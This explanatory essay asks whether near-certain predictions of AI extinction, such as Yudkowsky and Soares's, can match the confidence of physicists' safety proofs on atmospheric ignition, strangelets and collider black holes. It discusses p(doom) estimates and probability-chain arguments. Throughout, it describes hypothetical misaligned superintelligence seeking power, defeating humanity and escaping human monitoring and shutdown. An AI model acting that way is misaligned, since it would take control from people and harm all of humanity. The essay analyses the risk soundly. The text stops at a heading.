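# Ruling out a catastrophe and predicting one: can a near-certain forecast of AI doom be as secure as a physicist's proof of safety?

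## What is the difference between ruling out a catastrophe and predicting one?

Physicists and AI researchers have both made very confident statements about disasters that have never happened. In 1945, just before the first nuclear bomb test, the physicist Enrico Fermi offered to bet his colleagues on whether the blast would set the atmosphere on fire. Another physicist, Hans Bethe, had already calculated that such a fire was almost certainly impossible, as The Economist recounts in *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* Eighty years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task.

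Bethe concluded that the first atomic bomb test could not ignite the atmosphere. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Both claims were made with near certainty, though neither could be based on a record of past cases, the way the odds of dying in a plane crash are based on a century of flights. The first claim rules out a catastrophe, while the second predicts one. A sceptic can argue that a prediction of disaster cannot reach the confidence of a proof of safety, and that argument depends on distinguishing a few kinds of claim.

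### Will not, could, will

An exclusion claim is the claim that a given catastrophe will not happen, whatever values the unknown quantities take within stated limits. An occurrence claim is the claim that the catastrophe will happen. A possibility claim, that the catastrophe could happen, is much weaker than an occurrence claim.

Suppose eight people get into a goods lift with a limit of 1,000 kg, and every passenger weighs between 45 and 120 kg. Nobody needs to weigh them to know that the load is within the limit, because eight people at 120 kg come to 960 kg. The claim that the load is within the limit is an exclusion claim. It is supported by a worst-case bound, in which we set every uncertain quantity to the value most favourable to disaster and show that disaster still does not follow.

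Now a ninth person gets in. Nine people at 120 kg each would weigh 1,080 kg, so the engineer can no longer rule out an overload. An overload is possible but not proven, since nine people at 75 kg each would weigh only 675 kg. To be as sure of an overload as the engineer was of safety with eight aboard, one would have to show that the lift is overloaded even if everyone is as light as possible. That takes 23 people, who at 45 kg each would weigh 1,035 kg. With nine to 22 passengers, the bounds prove neither safety nor overload, and anyone who wants to say more has to estimate what the passengers actually weigh.

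To put the same point in symbols, let R be the range of values that the unknown quantities may take, and D the set of values at which disaster follows. The exclusion claim is that no point of R lies in D. Denying it means holding that at least one point does. The occurrence claim is that the actual point, whichever point of R it is, lies in D. Someone who does not know the actual point can be certain of the occurrence claim only if all of R lies in D. Otherwise, they have a credence, the probability a person assigns to a statement, which depends on how much of their probability they place inside D.

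### What exactly do the pessimists predict?

Yudkowsky and Soares's book predicts that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" if any company or group, anywhere on the planet, meets two conditions. It must build an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and the work must be "based on anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the full sentence. Yudkowsky and Soares add that they do not mean this as hyperbole, a line that Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* highlights.

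Yudkowsky and Soares reason from how companies make current AI systems. Engineers create a large language model by running an optimisation process that adjusts billions of numbers, not by writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from the finished numbers how the system will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence made this way to be misaligned, meaning that it would pursue aims its makers did not intend, and to win any conflict with humanity.

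The sentence is a conditional, so it leaves open whether anyone will build superhuman AI. The authors can therefore also write that "the situation is not hopeless", as Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site, notes, because people could decline to build it. Soares repeated both conditions on the Clearer Thinking podcast, where he spoke of building superhuman AI "anytime soon".

It is less clear how far the conditions stretch. "Anything remotely like" makes the claim broad, which is to the authors' credit, since a broad claim is easier to refute. But they don't say how much methods or understanding would have to change for the claim to lapse. If a superintelligence arrived and killed nobody, a defender could always answer that its makers' methods had by then changed enough. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has complained more generally that predictions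 of AI extinction are not falsifiable, in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. In the same September 2026 article, Soares describes the death of literally everyone as "the most likely outcome". That is much weaker than "will die", because the most likely of several outcomes can still have a probability well below 99%.

According to Kraus, Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives a higher figure. Business Insider reported his estimate of the chance of human extinction within the next hundred years as 99.9%, while Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, gives it as 99.99%. The chance of escape is ten times smaller under the second figure, at one in ten thousand rather than one in a thousand.

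In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, from 2024, the phrase "99.99 and many more nines" comes from Fridman, the host. When Fridman asks for the probability of doom over a hundred years, Yampolskiy answers that controlling a superintelligence indefinitely is impossible for the same sort of reason that building a perpetual motion machine is. His claim is not limited to present methods, so if he is right, better methods would not help. He also counts as bad outcomes futures in which people survive but have no control over anything, like animals in a zoo.

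The doom claim, in a form most of these writers could accept, is that superintelligence will almost certainly kill or permanently disempower humanity if anyone builds it with anything like present methods. This is a conditional occurrence claim, and "almost certainly" is the part in dispute.

### How widely do the estimates differ?

Many people who take the danger seriously do not accept the doom claim, or at least publish much lower values of p(doom), a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Evan Hubinger leads work at the AI company Anthropic on alignment science, which studies how to get an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend. His p(doom) set off press coverage in September 2026, including the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hubinger was giving a personal view and called the risk from present models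 low, but he said that researchers had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, as Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* reports. For comparison with individual estimates, Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces a survey of AI researchers from December 2024, and Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) describes a forecasting exercise that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2022 with 169 participants.

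| Whose estimate | Figure | Date | What it counts as doom | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | September 2026 | extinction of humanity within ten years | Los Angeles Times |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | August 2026 | not specified in the report | Scribner |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | quoted September 2026 | "a catastrophic outcome", with no time limit | Scribner |
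| AI researchers in a survey | median 10%; middle half from 1% to 25% | December 2024 | extinction or extreme disempowerment | Hanania |
| Specialists in existential risk | median 4.75% | 2022 | extinction through AI by 2100 | Shendruk |

These numbers are not all estimates of the same thing. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that people use different definitions and often leave out the time horizon. Some count only human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

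The condition in the doom claim matters even more. Suppose a person is 95% sure that superintelligence built by present methods would kill everyone, but thinks there is only a 12% chance that anyone will build it in the next ten years. If they consider no other route to extinction by AI, their p(doom) for the decade is 0.12 × 0.95, or about 11%. That is close to Hubinger's number, even though this person very nearly accepts the doom claim. A low p(doom) with a deadline is therefore weak evidence of what someone thinks would happen if superintelligence arrived.

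Odds also show how far apart the camps are better than percentages do. The odds of doom are the probability of doom divided by the probability of escape. A credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 90% is odds of 9 to 1, so evidence that moved someone from 10% to 90% would have to multiply their odds by 81. Moving from 90% to 99.99%, which is odds of 9,999 to 1, takes a further factor of about 1,100. A commenter in *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities*, an online discussion among people who follow AI alignment, makes much the same point, that 10% and 90% are not very different in terms of the evidence needed. By this measure, Hubinger is nearer to a 90% pessimist than the 90% pessimist is to Yampolskiy. Going beyond 90% needs a special kind of support, and a proof of safety is one model of what that support might look like.

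### Why might a prediction of doom be unable to match a proof of safety?

Critics have disputed the near-certainty of the doom claim on several grounds, usually one at a time. The following argument reconstructs their case by putting their points in order and adding the steps that connect them to the physicists' proof of safety.

1. The famous high-confidence results about unprecedented disasters were mostly exclusion claims.
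2. Those results drew their strength from worst-case bounds.
3. Worst-case bounds are hard to turn round into occurrence claims.
4. The doom claim is an occurrence claim about a complex process that involves people.
5. So the doom claim cannot have the kind of confidence that those results had.

The historical premise is the easiest to check. The Economist sets Bethe's result, that the fire would not happen, beside modern estimates of AI risk. Premises 2 and 3, about bounds, are the connecting steps. Premise 3 is right to use "hard" rather than "impossible", since the lift with 23 people aboard shows that a bound from the other end is sometimes available. *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* explores what such a bound would be for AI by supposing that the Manhattan Project's calculation had come out the other way, and asks whether someone could prove today that alignment is impossible.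 Such a proof would give the doom claim much of what it lacks according to premise 3.

Kraus argues most directly for premise 4. He thinks the risk of extinction depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. All three are open questions, and people can influence each of them. Laboratories could tighten their security, companies could use cheaper AI models to monitor more capable ones, and a public alarmed by smaller disasters could push governments to act. Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes write as if society would drift into superintelligence without responding to the danger. The optimists in the Los Angeles Times article argue more crudely that most doomsday scenarios, including the Y2K computer bug, never happened because people and governments noticed the problem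 and fixed it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's conditions partly weaken this objection. Their doom claim is about what follows if somebody builds superintelligence with methods like today's, so neither a treaty that stopped anyone from building it nor a breakthrough that left present methods far behind would count against the claim. But Yudkowsky and Soares still have to predict a good deal of human action within those conditions, such as monitoring, containment and the response to a first attempted takeover.

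The conclusion has the most supporters, though their reasons differ. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two academics whom Shendruk quotes, write that forecasters of AI extinction have no special "knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. Hinton would partly agree. Scribner reports that in the August interview in which Hinton gave 10–20%, he called all such numbers wild guesses. The person who opened the discussion of very high and very low probabilities argues that alignment researchers have no settled theory to work from, so nobody should be extremely sure in either direction. When pressed for a limit, this writer accepted anything from 10% to 90% as reasonable and objected only to more extreme figures. Kraus calls Yudkowsky's 99.5% premature and also says that it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory.

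That last remark fits the logic of the lift. If the whole argument succeeds, it undermines the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain, but it doesn't rule catastrophe out. Someone could accept all five statements and still think superintelligence would more likely than not kill everyone.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that only a bound like the physicists' can justify near-certainty about something that has never happened. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this assumption, holding that the loss of human control is an "easy call", in the phrase of AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), even if the steps leading to it are hard to foresee.

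## What did the confident calculations of the past establish?

The fear of setting fire to the atmosphere began in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller asked a handful of colleagues in Berkeley whether an atomic bomb could heat the surrounding air until its nitrogen began to fuse. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. That energy might heat the next layer of air, and so on around the planet. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes Bethe's 1991 recollection of the episode. Bethe's reassuring calculation rested on how unlikely two nitrogen nuclei were to penetrate each other.

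Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, whose calculations Bethe thought were much better than his own. In August 1946, a year after the first atomic bombs, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a secret Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602). It contains a worst-case bound simple enough to follow step by step.

### Why the air does not burn

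A nuclear fire in air can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Most of the loss is radiation. In very hot air, free electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that the atmosphere is transparent to those X-rays, so the energy escapes. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, which they called the safety factor. As long as the ratio stays above one, the fire dies out.

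Physicists understood the radiation well enough to calculate the energy loss. The energy gain depended on how often nitrogen nuclei fuse when they meet, which nobody had measured, so Konopinski and his two co-authors used a value they expected to be too high. Physicists express the chance of a nuclear reaction as a cross section, the target area one nucleus presents to another. LA-602 assumes 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), roughly the geometric size of the nuclei, as though every pair that touched would fuse. In the more pessimistic version of the calculation, the three kept this value even for slow collisions, in which electric repulsion normally holds the nuclei apart. They also assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield of the most energetic outcome they thought common, and that all of this energy stayed in the air nearby.

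LA-602 calls its assumptions about nitrogen "rather extravagant", and the few relevant measurements supported that description. Experimenters had fired neutrons and alpha particles at nitrogen and measured a peak cross section of about an eighth of a barn, a sixteenth of what LA-602 assumes for two nitrogen nuclei.

Even so, the loss exceeded the gain at every temperature. The safety factor fell as the air got hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or roughly 116 billion degrees. Since the gain rises in proportion to the cross section, nitrogen would have needed a cross section of more than 3.2 barns to sustain a fire even at that temperature.

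Bethe (1946), writing for the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described bombs of the time as safe "by enormous margins". The much smaller margin of 1.6 applies to air more than 100,000 times hotter than the one million degrees or so that he estimated for the air around an exploding bomb. His estimate was that low partly because the bomb's casing and firing mechanism, which weigh many times more than its active material, keep the temperature down. Even at 20 million degrees, his figure for the centre of an ordinary star, the air would radiate at least 10²⁶ times as much energy as the most likely reactions he considered would produce.

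Heating a tiny pocket of air to such a temperature would not be enough, because the particles from each fusion would escape before sharing their energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated that a bomb would have to heat more than 1,000 cubic metres of air. Heating just the nitrogen nuclei in 1,000 cubic metres to 10 MeV takes about 10¹⁷ joules, the energy of some 23 million tonnes of TNT, or more than a thousand bombs of the 20-kiloton kind tested in 1945. This estimate excludes the energy that would leak away or go into the electrons.

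Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that even if somebody built a bomb large enough to start a chain reaction in air, a further loss of energy would stop it. In a large fireball the X-rays have to cross so much hot gas that many of them hit electrons on the way out (Compton scattering), and on average they take energy from those electrons. The fireball then loses energy even faster than the first calculation allowed for.

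Bethe had a separate check that did not depend on estimated cross sections. The elements abundant in air and water are also abundant in stars. If their nuclei reacted readily at any temperature up to 20 million degrees, the stars would have used them up or would shine far more brightly. He treated this only as supporting evidence, because physicists infer the temperature inside a star from theory rather than measuring it.

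### Was it a proof of impossibility?

According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists knew by the time of the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, in July 1945, that igniting the atmosphere was impossible. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller claimed less a year later. They concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that unlimited spread was less likely still. They left open the distant possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way. They also warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might be a worldwide catastrophe, because of ground shock and radioactive contamination. They ended by recommending more work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

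Accounts differ on how sure anyone could have been in July 1945 that the Trinity test would not ignite the atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke write that without measured fusion rates, ignition "could not be deemed impossible" before the test. Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain ignition would not happen.

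Bethe's 1946 article shows that he had a good reason to be certain, though a theoretical one. The nuclei in bomb-heated air move more slowly than those that physicists collide in laboratories. He was extrapolating to lower energies, where he could rely on a quantum theory that experiments with light nuclei had always confirmed. He thought the main danger was an unknown resonance, an energy at which two nuclei react unusually readily. Even with the strongest possible resonance, his result was many powers of ten short of a chain reaction.

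In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion turned out to be less likely than Teller and his co-authors had assumed in 1946. The measurements confirmed that their figure of 2 barns was an overestimate, which they could only argue at the time. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, went further and concluded that nothing could set off a spreading nuclear detonation in the Earth's air or oceans.

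Like the 1,000 kg in the lift, the bound also had stated limits. Bethe expected any future bomb to be safe in this respect, but he called a new analysis before each improved design "absolutely essential". A calculation can also leave out a reaction that matters, as happened with the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb of 1954. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that scientists who call a disaster completely impossible have shown only that it is impossible if their argument is sound. LA-602 is better described as a strong claim to have ruled out one kind of fire.

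### Strangelets at Brookhaven

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to switch on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine for smashing gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it would make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow, perhaps until it consumed the Earth.

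Because theory could not settle whether stable strangelets exist, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for a bound in astronomical evidence. The Moon has survived billions of years of hits from cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei from space. But a strangelet made on the Moon might be moving at nearly the speed of light and break up in its next collision, whereas RHIC's two beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* adds that the Moon's survival gives no bound at all if only collisions involving gold-like nuclei at RHIC's energies count.

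Dar and colleagues closed this gap by counting only the rare cosmic rays of nearly equal energy that meet almost head-on in space. They assumed that strangelets form only from very heavy nuclei such as lead and gold, and only above RHIC's energy. Both assumptions reduce the number of strangelets that would have formed naturally, and so weaken the evidence for safety. Any slow strangelets made in space would collect in the gas between the stars, end up inside new stars and destroy them.

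If p is the chance that one collision at RHIC makes a dangerous strangelet, then on these assumptions a star of the Sun's mass would contain 10¹⁶ × p strangelets on average. A galaxy that replaces its 25 billion stars over ten billion years replaces 2.5 stars a year, so it would lose 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p stars a year to strangelets. Each loss would look something like a supernova, an exploding star. A typical galaxy has at most about five supernovae in a thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed an extra 2.5. The losses must therefore be below 0.0025 a year, so p must be below 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC was due to produce 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the risk is less than 2 in a billion per year.

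Dar and colleagues expressed this as 500 million years of safe running. If strangelets eat stars too slowly to cause a visible explosion, the most pessimistic version of the estimate still allows five million years. They asked whether they could exclude the disaster "beyond the shadow of a doubt", but settled on "beyond reasonable doubt". The bound would not hold if, for instance, strangelets stopped growing when they reached the mass of the Earth, because nobody would notice a core that small inside a star. Dar and colleagues estimated that this would require a coincidence of about one part in 10⁴⁹. A more serious loophole, that strangelets might decay in space before any star could collect them, came to light soon afterwards.

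Their bound also weakens quickly at higher energies. At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was then building, heavy nuclei would collide with about 30 times the energy. Cosmic rays that energetic are much rarer, and Dar and colleagues found that the safety margin shrank by a factor of about 53,000. With a similar number of collisions, the bound would rise from 2 in a billion per year to roughly one in ten thousand. They advised improving the bound or relying more on the theory of such collisions. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) relied on theory, arguing that strangelets become less likely as the energy goes up.

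### Black holes at CERN

The LHC also raised fears of black holes, because in some theories with extra dimensions of space, its collisions could create microscopic ones. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave a reason to think the collisions were safe, supposed that it was wrong, and then looked for another.

Almost all physicists expect a black hole this small to evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. If it didn't, it would usually carry an electric charge from the particles that formed it. Cosmic rays would have been making the same charged black holes for billions of years. Ordinary electrical drag would have stopped the lighter ones inside the Earth and the heavier ones inside the Sun, yet both the Earth and the Sun have survived.

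If the black hole also lost its charge, the Earth's survival would not show that the LHC is safe, because a neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the planet, while a slower one from the LHC might stay. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which a black hole could lose its charge without evaporating, but they couldn't strictly exclude it. How fast a trapped black hole grows depends mainly on the crossover distance, below which gravity acts in the extra dimensions and is much stronger than usual. Gravity behaves normally beyond this distance, but nobody knows how long it is.

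If the crossover distance is below about 20 nanometres, even the fastest possible growth of a black hole would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would get stuck in white dwarfs, the dense remnants of dead stars, and would destroy them even at the slowest possible rate of growth. But astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old, so black holes of this kind cannot exist. The two ranges overlap, so at least one argument applies whatever the crossover distance is.

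Neutron stars, which are even denser, provided a further check. If the danger were real, they too would have been vanishing, unless the most energetic cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei and cosmic neutrinos are also either missing or unusually unreactive.

The black hole paper concluded that there is "no risk of any significance whatsoever". CERN's physicists never published odds for a black hole disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), though Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No calculation in the black hole paper produces that number, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure they hadn't made a mistake. Physicists also have to redo the argument for each new machine. Sokolov and Pshirkov did so in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV* (2016), for a proposed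 collider several times more powerful than the LHC.

### What do these results have in common?

In each case, the physicists found a quantity that well-tested laws describe, even though much of the surrounding physics was unknown. Physicists knew how hot electrons radiate, for example, but not how nitrogen nuclei fuse at 10 MeV. Giddings and Mangano did not need to know what happens inside a microscopic black hole to estimate its growth, because at a distance it acts only through its gravity and by absorbing matter.

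The physicists also knew which assumptions would overstate the danger. More fusion always means more heat, so they could set the value for fusion too high. For the black holes, the cautious assumption was fast growth inside the Earth but slow growth in a white dwarf, because slow growth would let the star survive even if dangerous black holes existed. The cautious assumption is much harder to identify when the unknown is a human reaction. A government that panicked over a dangerous AI system might shut the project down or start a rival one, so it is unclear whether assuming a stronger reaction would overstate or understate the danger.

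Finally, each argument concerned a condition necessary for the disaster. A nuclear fire cannot spread if it loses more energy than it gains, whatever else is true of it. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, listed four conditions that would all have to hold for a strangelet disaster: strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough to do harm, the stable form of these lumps is negatively charged, and a collision of heavy nuclei can make such a lump.

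This is why none of the physicists had to forecast a course of events. Dar and colleagues didn't try to estimate how long a strangelet would take to sink to the centre of a planet, and LA-602 doesn't predict what a particular explosion would look like. Bethe, too, could rule out a catastrophe at Trinity without being sure that the test would succeed. He told Horgan that he never thought the atmosphere would catch fire, but that he did worry that the initiator, a component he had helped to design, would fail and the bomb he had spent years working towards would fizzle.

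The history supports the sceptic's claim that the famous results were exclusion claims. It gives less support to the claim that their strength came from worst-case bounds. LA-602, the 1999 strangelet bound and the work on black holes did rely on such bounds. But Jaffe and colleagues did not regard the bounds from cosmic rays as central to the case for RHIC's safety, and they were wary of worst-case reasoning: "No limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". They were confident because several independent and robust theoretical arguments would all have had to be wrong for a disaster to happen. They admitted that physicists cannot use the theory of quarks to predict complex phenomena reliably, but thought it trustworthy where it left a safety margin of many orders of magnitude. If that is a good enough reason for near-certainty, then near-certainty does not require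 a worst-case bound, and a pessimist about AI is entitled to look for comparable arguments.

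## Why can one missing step rule a disaster out, while a prediction needs every step?

Physicists ruled out a burning atmosphere by comparing two quantities, whereas anyone who predicts AI doom has to defend a chain of events. Logic itself doesn't favour claims of safety over claims of disaster, though this difference can suggest otherwise.

Let x stand for the unknown quantities and h(x) for the hazard they produce, scaled so that disaster follows whenever h is above 1. In the goods lift, h is the load divided by 1,000 kg. An exclusion claim is certain if the maximum of h over every permitted x is below 1, and an occurrence claim is certain if the minimum is above 1. With eight passengers the maximum is 0.96, and with 23 the minimum is 1.035. LA-602 relied on such a maximum, since the energy gained was never more than about 0.6 of the energy lost.

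These two conditions are symmetric. If we measure safety instead of hazard, by s = 1/h, the claim that the minimum of h is above 1 becomes the claim that the maximum of s is below 1. So predicting a disaster is the same as ruling out survival. If predictions of catastrophe are harder to establish, it must be because of what people have to put bounds on.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Most disasters need several things to happen together, as with the four conditions for a strangelet disaster at RHIC. Suppose a disaster needs conditions C₁ to Cₙ. They cannot all hold more often than the least likely one does, so:

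P(disaster) ≤ the smallest of P(C₁), …, P(Cₙ)

A limit from below requires something extra, namely that the conditions together are enough to cause the disaster. In that case the disaster fails to happen only if at least one condition fails, and the chance of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the separate chances:

P(disaster) ≥ 1 − [P(not C₁) + … + P(not Cₙ)]

Both limits hold however the conditions depend on one another.

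If a disaster requires six conditions and a physicist shows that one of them has a probability of at most one in a million, the disaster is also at most that likely, and she can ignore the other five. For a forecaster to guarantee a 99% probability of disaster, the six conditions' chances of failing can add up to at most 1%. Split equally, that is about 0.17% each, so every condition must have a probability of about 99.83%. The table gives the figures for other levels of confidence.

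| Probability of each of the six conditions | Guaranteed minimum for the disaster | If the conditions are independent | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 53% | 90% |
| 99% | 94% | 94% | 99% |
| 99.83% | 99% | 99% | 99.83% |

The last column applies when the conditions are either all true or all false. Even then, someone who is 90% sure of each condition can be at most 90% sure of the disaster.

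The forecaster also has to know that the list of conditions is complete. An overlooked seventh condition could only make the disaster less likely, so the physicist's conclusion would still hold, but the forecast could be wrong.

These advantages disappear if the disaster can happen by several separate routes. A forecaster who is sure of one route can ignore the rest, because the disaster is at least as likely as its most likely route. Ruling the disaster out requires showing that every route is blocked, and LA-602 ruled out only one kind of fire. Much of the argument over AI is about whether doom requires many things to go wrong or survival requires many things to go right.

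Human responses make the minimum of h especially hard to bound. If the reservoir above a village holds too little water to reach the lowest doorstep, an engineer can say that a burst dam will drown nobody, without knowing anything about the villagers. If it holds enough to cover the roofs, the outcome depends on whether somebody repairs the dam, hears a siren or walks uphill. To prove that the villagers will drown, the engineer would have to show that they drown even if people respond in the most helpful way possible. The forecast itself might also prompt the villagers to leave, whereas nothing physicists publish changes how nitrogen nuclei behave.

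A pessimist about AI can deal with this by limiting the responses that count, as Yudkowsky and Soares do by making their prediction conditional. The pessimist can also argue that the remaining responses make no difference, because a superintelligence would defeat them all.

### Two estimates built from chains

The best-known step-by-step estimate of the risk from AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He gave a probability to each of six premises about the period up to 2070, assuming for each one that the earlier premises were true.

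1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform people at important tasks (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
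6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The doom claim assumes that somebody builds the dangerous system, so the fairest comparison leaves out the first two premises, which raises the product of Carlsmith's original numbers to about 10%.

A more recent chain comes from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets it out in a rebuttal. The blogger lists five things that could save humanity and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have failed. He gives a 10% chance that nobody ever builds an AI able to seize power, a 70% chance that ordinary training makes such an AI safe, and a 70% chance that better alignment methods do. He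 gives a 60% chance that people catch a dangerous AI and shut it down, and a 20% chance that an AI couldn't defeat humanity even if it tried. Doom requires all five to fail, so his estimates put its probability at 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%.

Bentham's Bulldog finds even this number appalling. He thinks a person is more likely to die because a misaligned superintelligence kills everybody than in a car accident, and he puts the chance of a disaster from people misusing AI at another 8%. But he is far from accepting the doom claim, since his estimate of the chance of doom from misalignment rises only from 2.6% to 2.9% if somebody does build the system.

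The answer depends heavily on the middle of the chain. If the three middle safeguards each had a 60% chance of failing, instead of 30%, 30% and 40%, the product would be about 16%. Few people could say with confidence which set of numbers is right.

### Does splitting a claim into stages bias the answer?

Yudkowsky calls the error he sees in such calculations the multiple-stage fallacy. As Harms quotes him, people don't update enough after each stage, overlook other ways of reaching a stage, and tend to choose middling probabilities. Listing enough stages can therefore make almost anything look improbable.

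An election forecast illustrates the failure to update. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at about 2%. He reached that figure by assuming that Trump had to survive six stages, with a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who survives three stages is probably stronger than he first seemed.

For example, suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong candidate has a 95% chance of surviving each stage, and a weak one has a 5% chance. Before the contest starts, the chance of surviving any given stage is 50%, as in Silver's calculation. Yet the chance of surviving all six is about 37%, because strong candidates usually survive all six. After a candidate survives three stages, the chance of surviving the next is 95%.

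Bentham's Bulldog knew of the fallacy and tried to avoid it by supposing at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. Harms thinks he didn't take those suppositions seriously enough. Ordinary training includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which engineers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly. At the third stage, Bentham's Bulldog is supposing that this method has already failed, yet he is optimistic partly because he thinks engineers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning and train it in many environments.

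Harms suggests merging the second and third stages. The blogger gives each a 70% chance of success, so the probability that both fail is only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and he would then have to say that alignment of one sort or another has a 91% chance of success. Merging stages is a useful check on any chain because it can reveal a bold claim behind modest-sounding estimates, and 91% sounds bold when there is no tested method for aligning superintelligence.

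Harms also points to routes to doom that the chain leaves out. A single hostile AI might do enormous damage even if most others are aligned, and people might lose control gradually through economic competition. He is right that these belong in a total probability of doom. But they don't all support the scenario in which a misaligned superintelligence defeats humanity. Harms admits that counting deaths from misuse as support for the book's title comes close to changing the subject.

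Splitting a forecast into steps can also bias the estimated chance of doom upwards, as one of Harms's own examples shows. If someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving each of the next hundred years with superintelligence, the chance of doom within the century is 63%, even though each yearly guess looks cautious. Harms then makes a similar split in his own argument. He writes that for people to stop a dangerous AI that already exists, it must be frightening, and they must notice, unite against it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. Giving each step 80% puts the chance of success at about one in three, instead of the blogger's 60%. But people who had noticed, united and won would be far more likely than usual to agree on a ban, so Harms's list needs the same correction he demands of others.

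Yudkowsky's most scathing example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's step-by-step estimate of the chances that cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman accepts that people can misuse the method. But it seems hard to avoid altogether, because someone who gives a single overall number still has to judge each necessary step, only without showing those judgements.

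The objection gives good reason to distrust 2.6%, but it does little to support a claim of 99%, because the upper limit on the probability of doom doesn't come from multiplying the probabilities of the steps. If doom requires a step that has a 5% chance of failing, the probability of doom is at most 95%, however the steps depend on each other. To refute 99%, a sceptic needs only one necessary step that reasonable people can give more than a 1% chance of failing. The pessimist's best answer is that the step isn't necessary, because there are other routes to doom.

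### Survival as the long list

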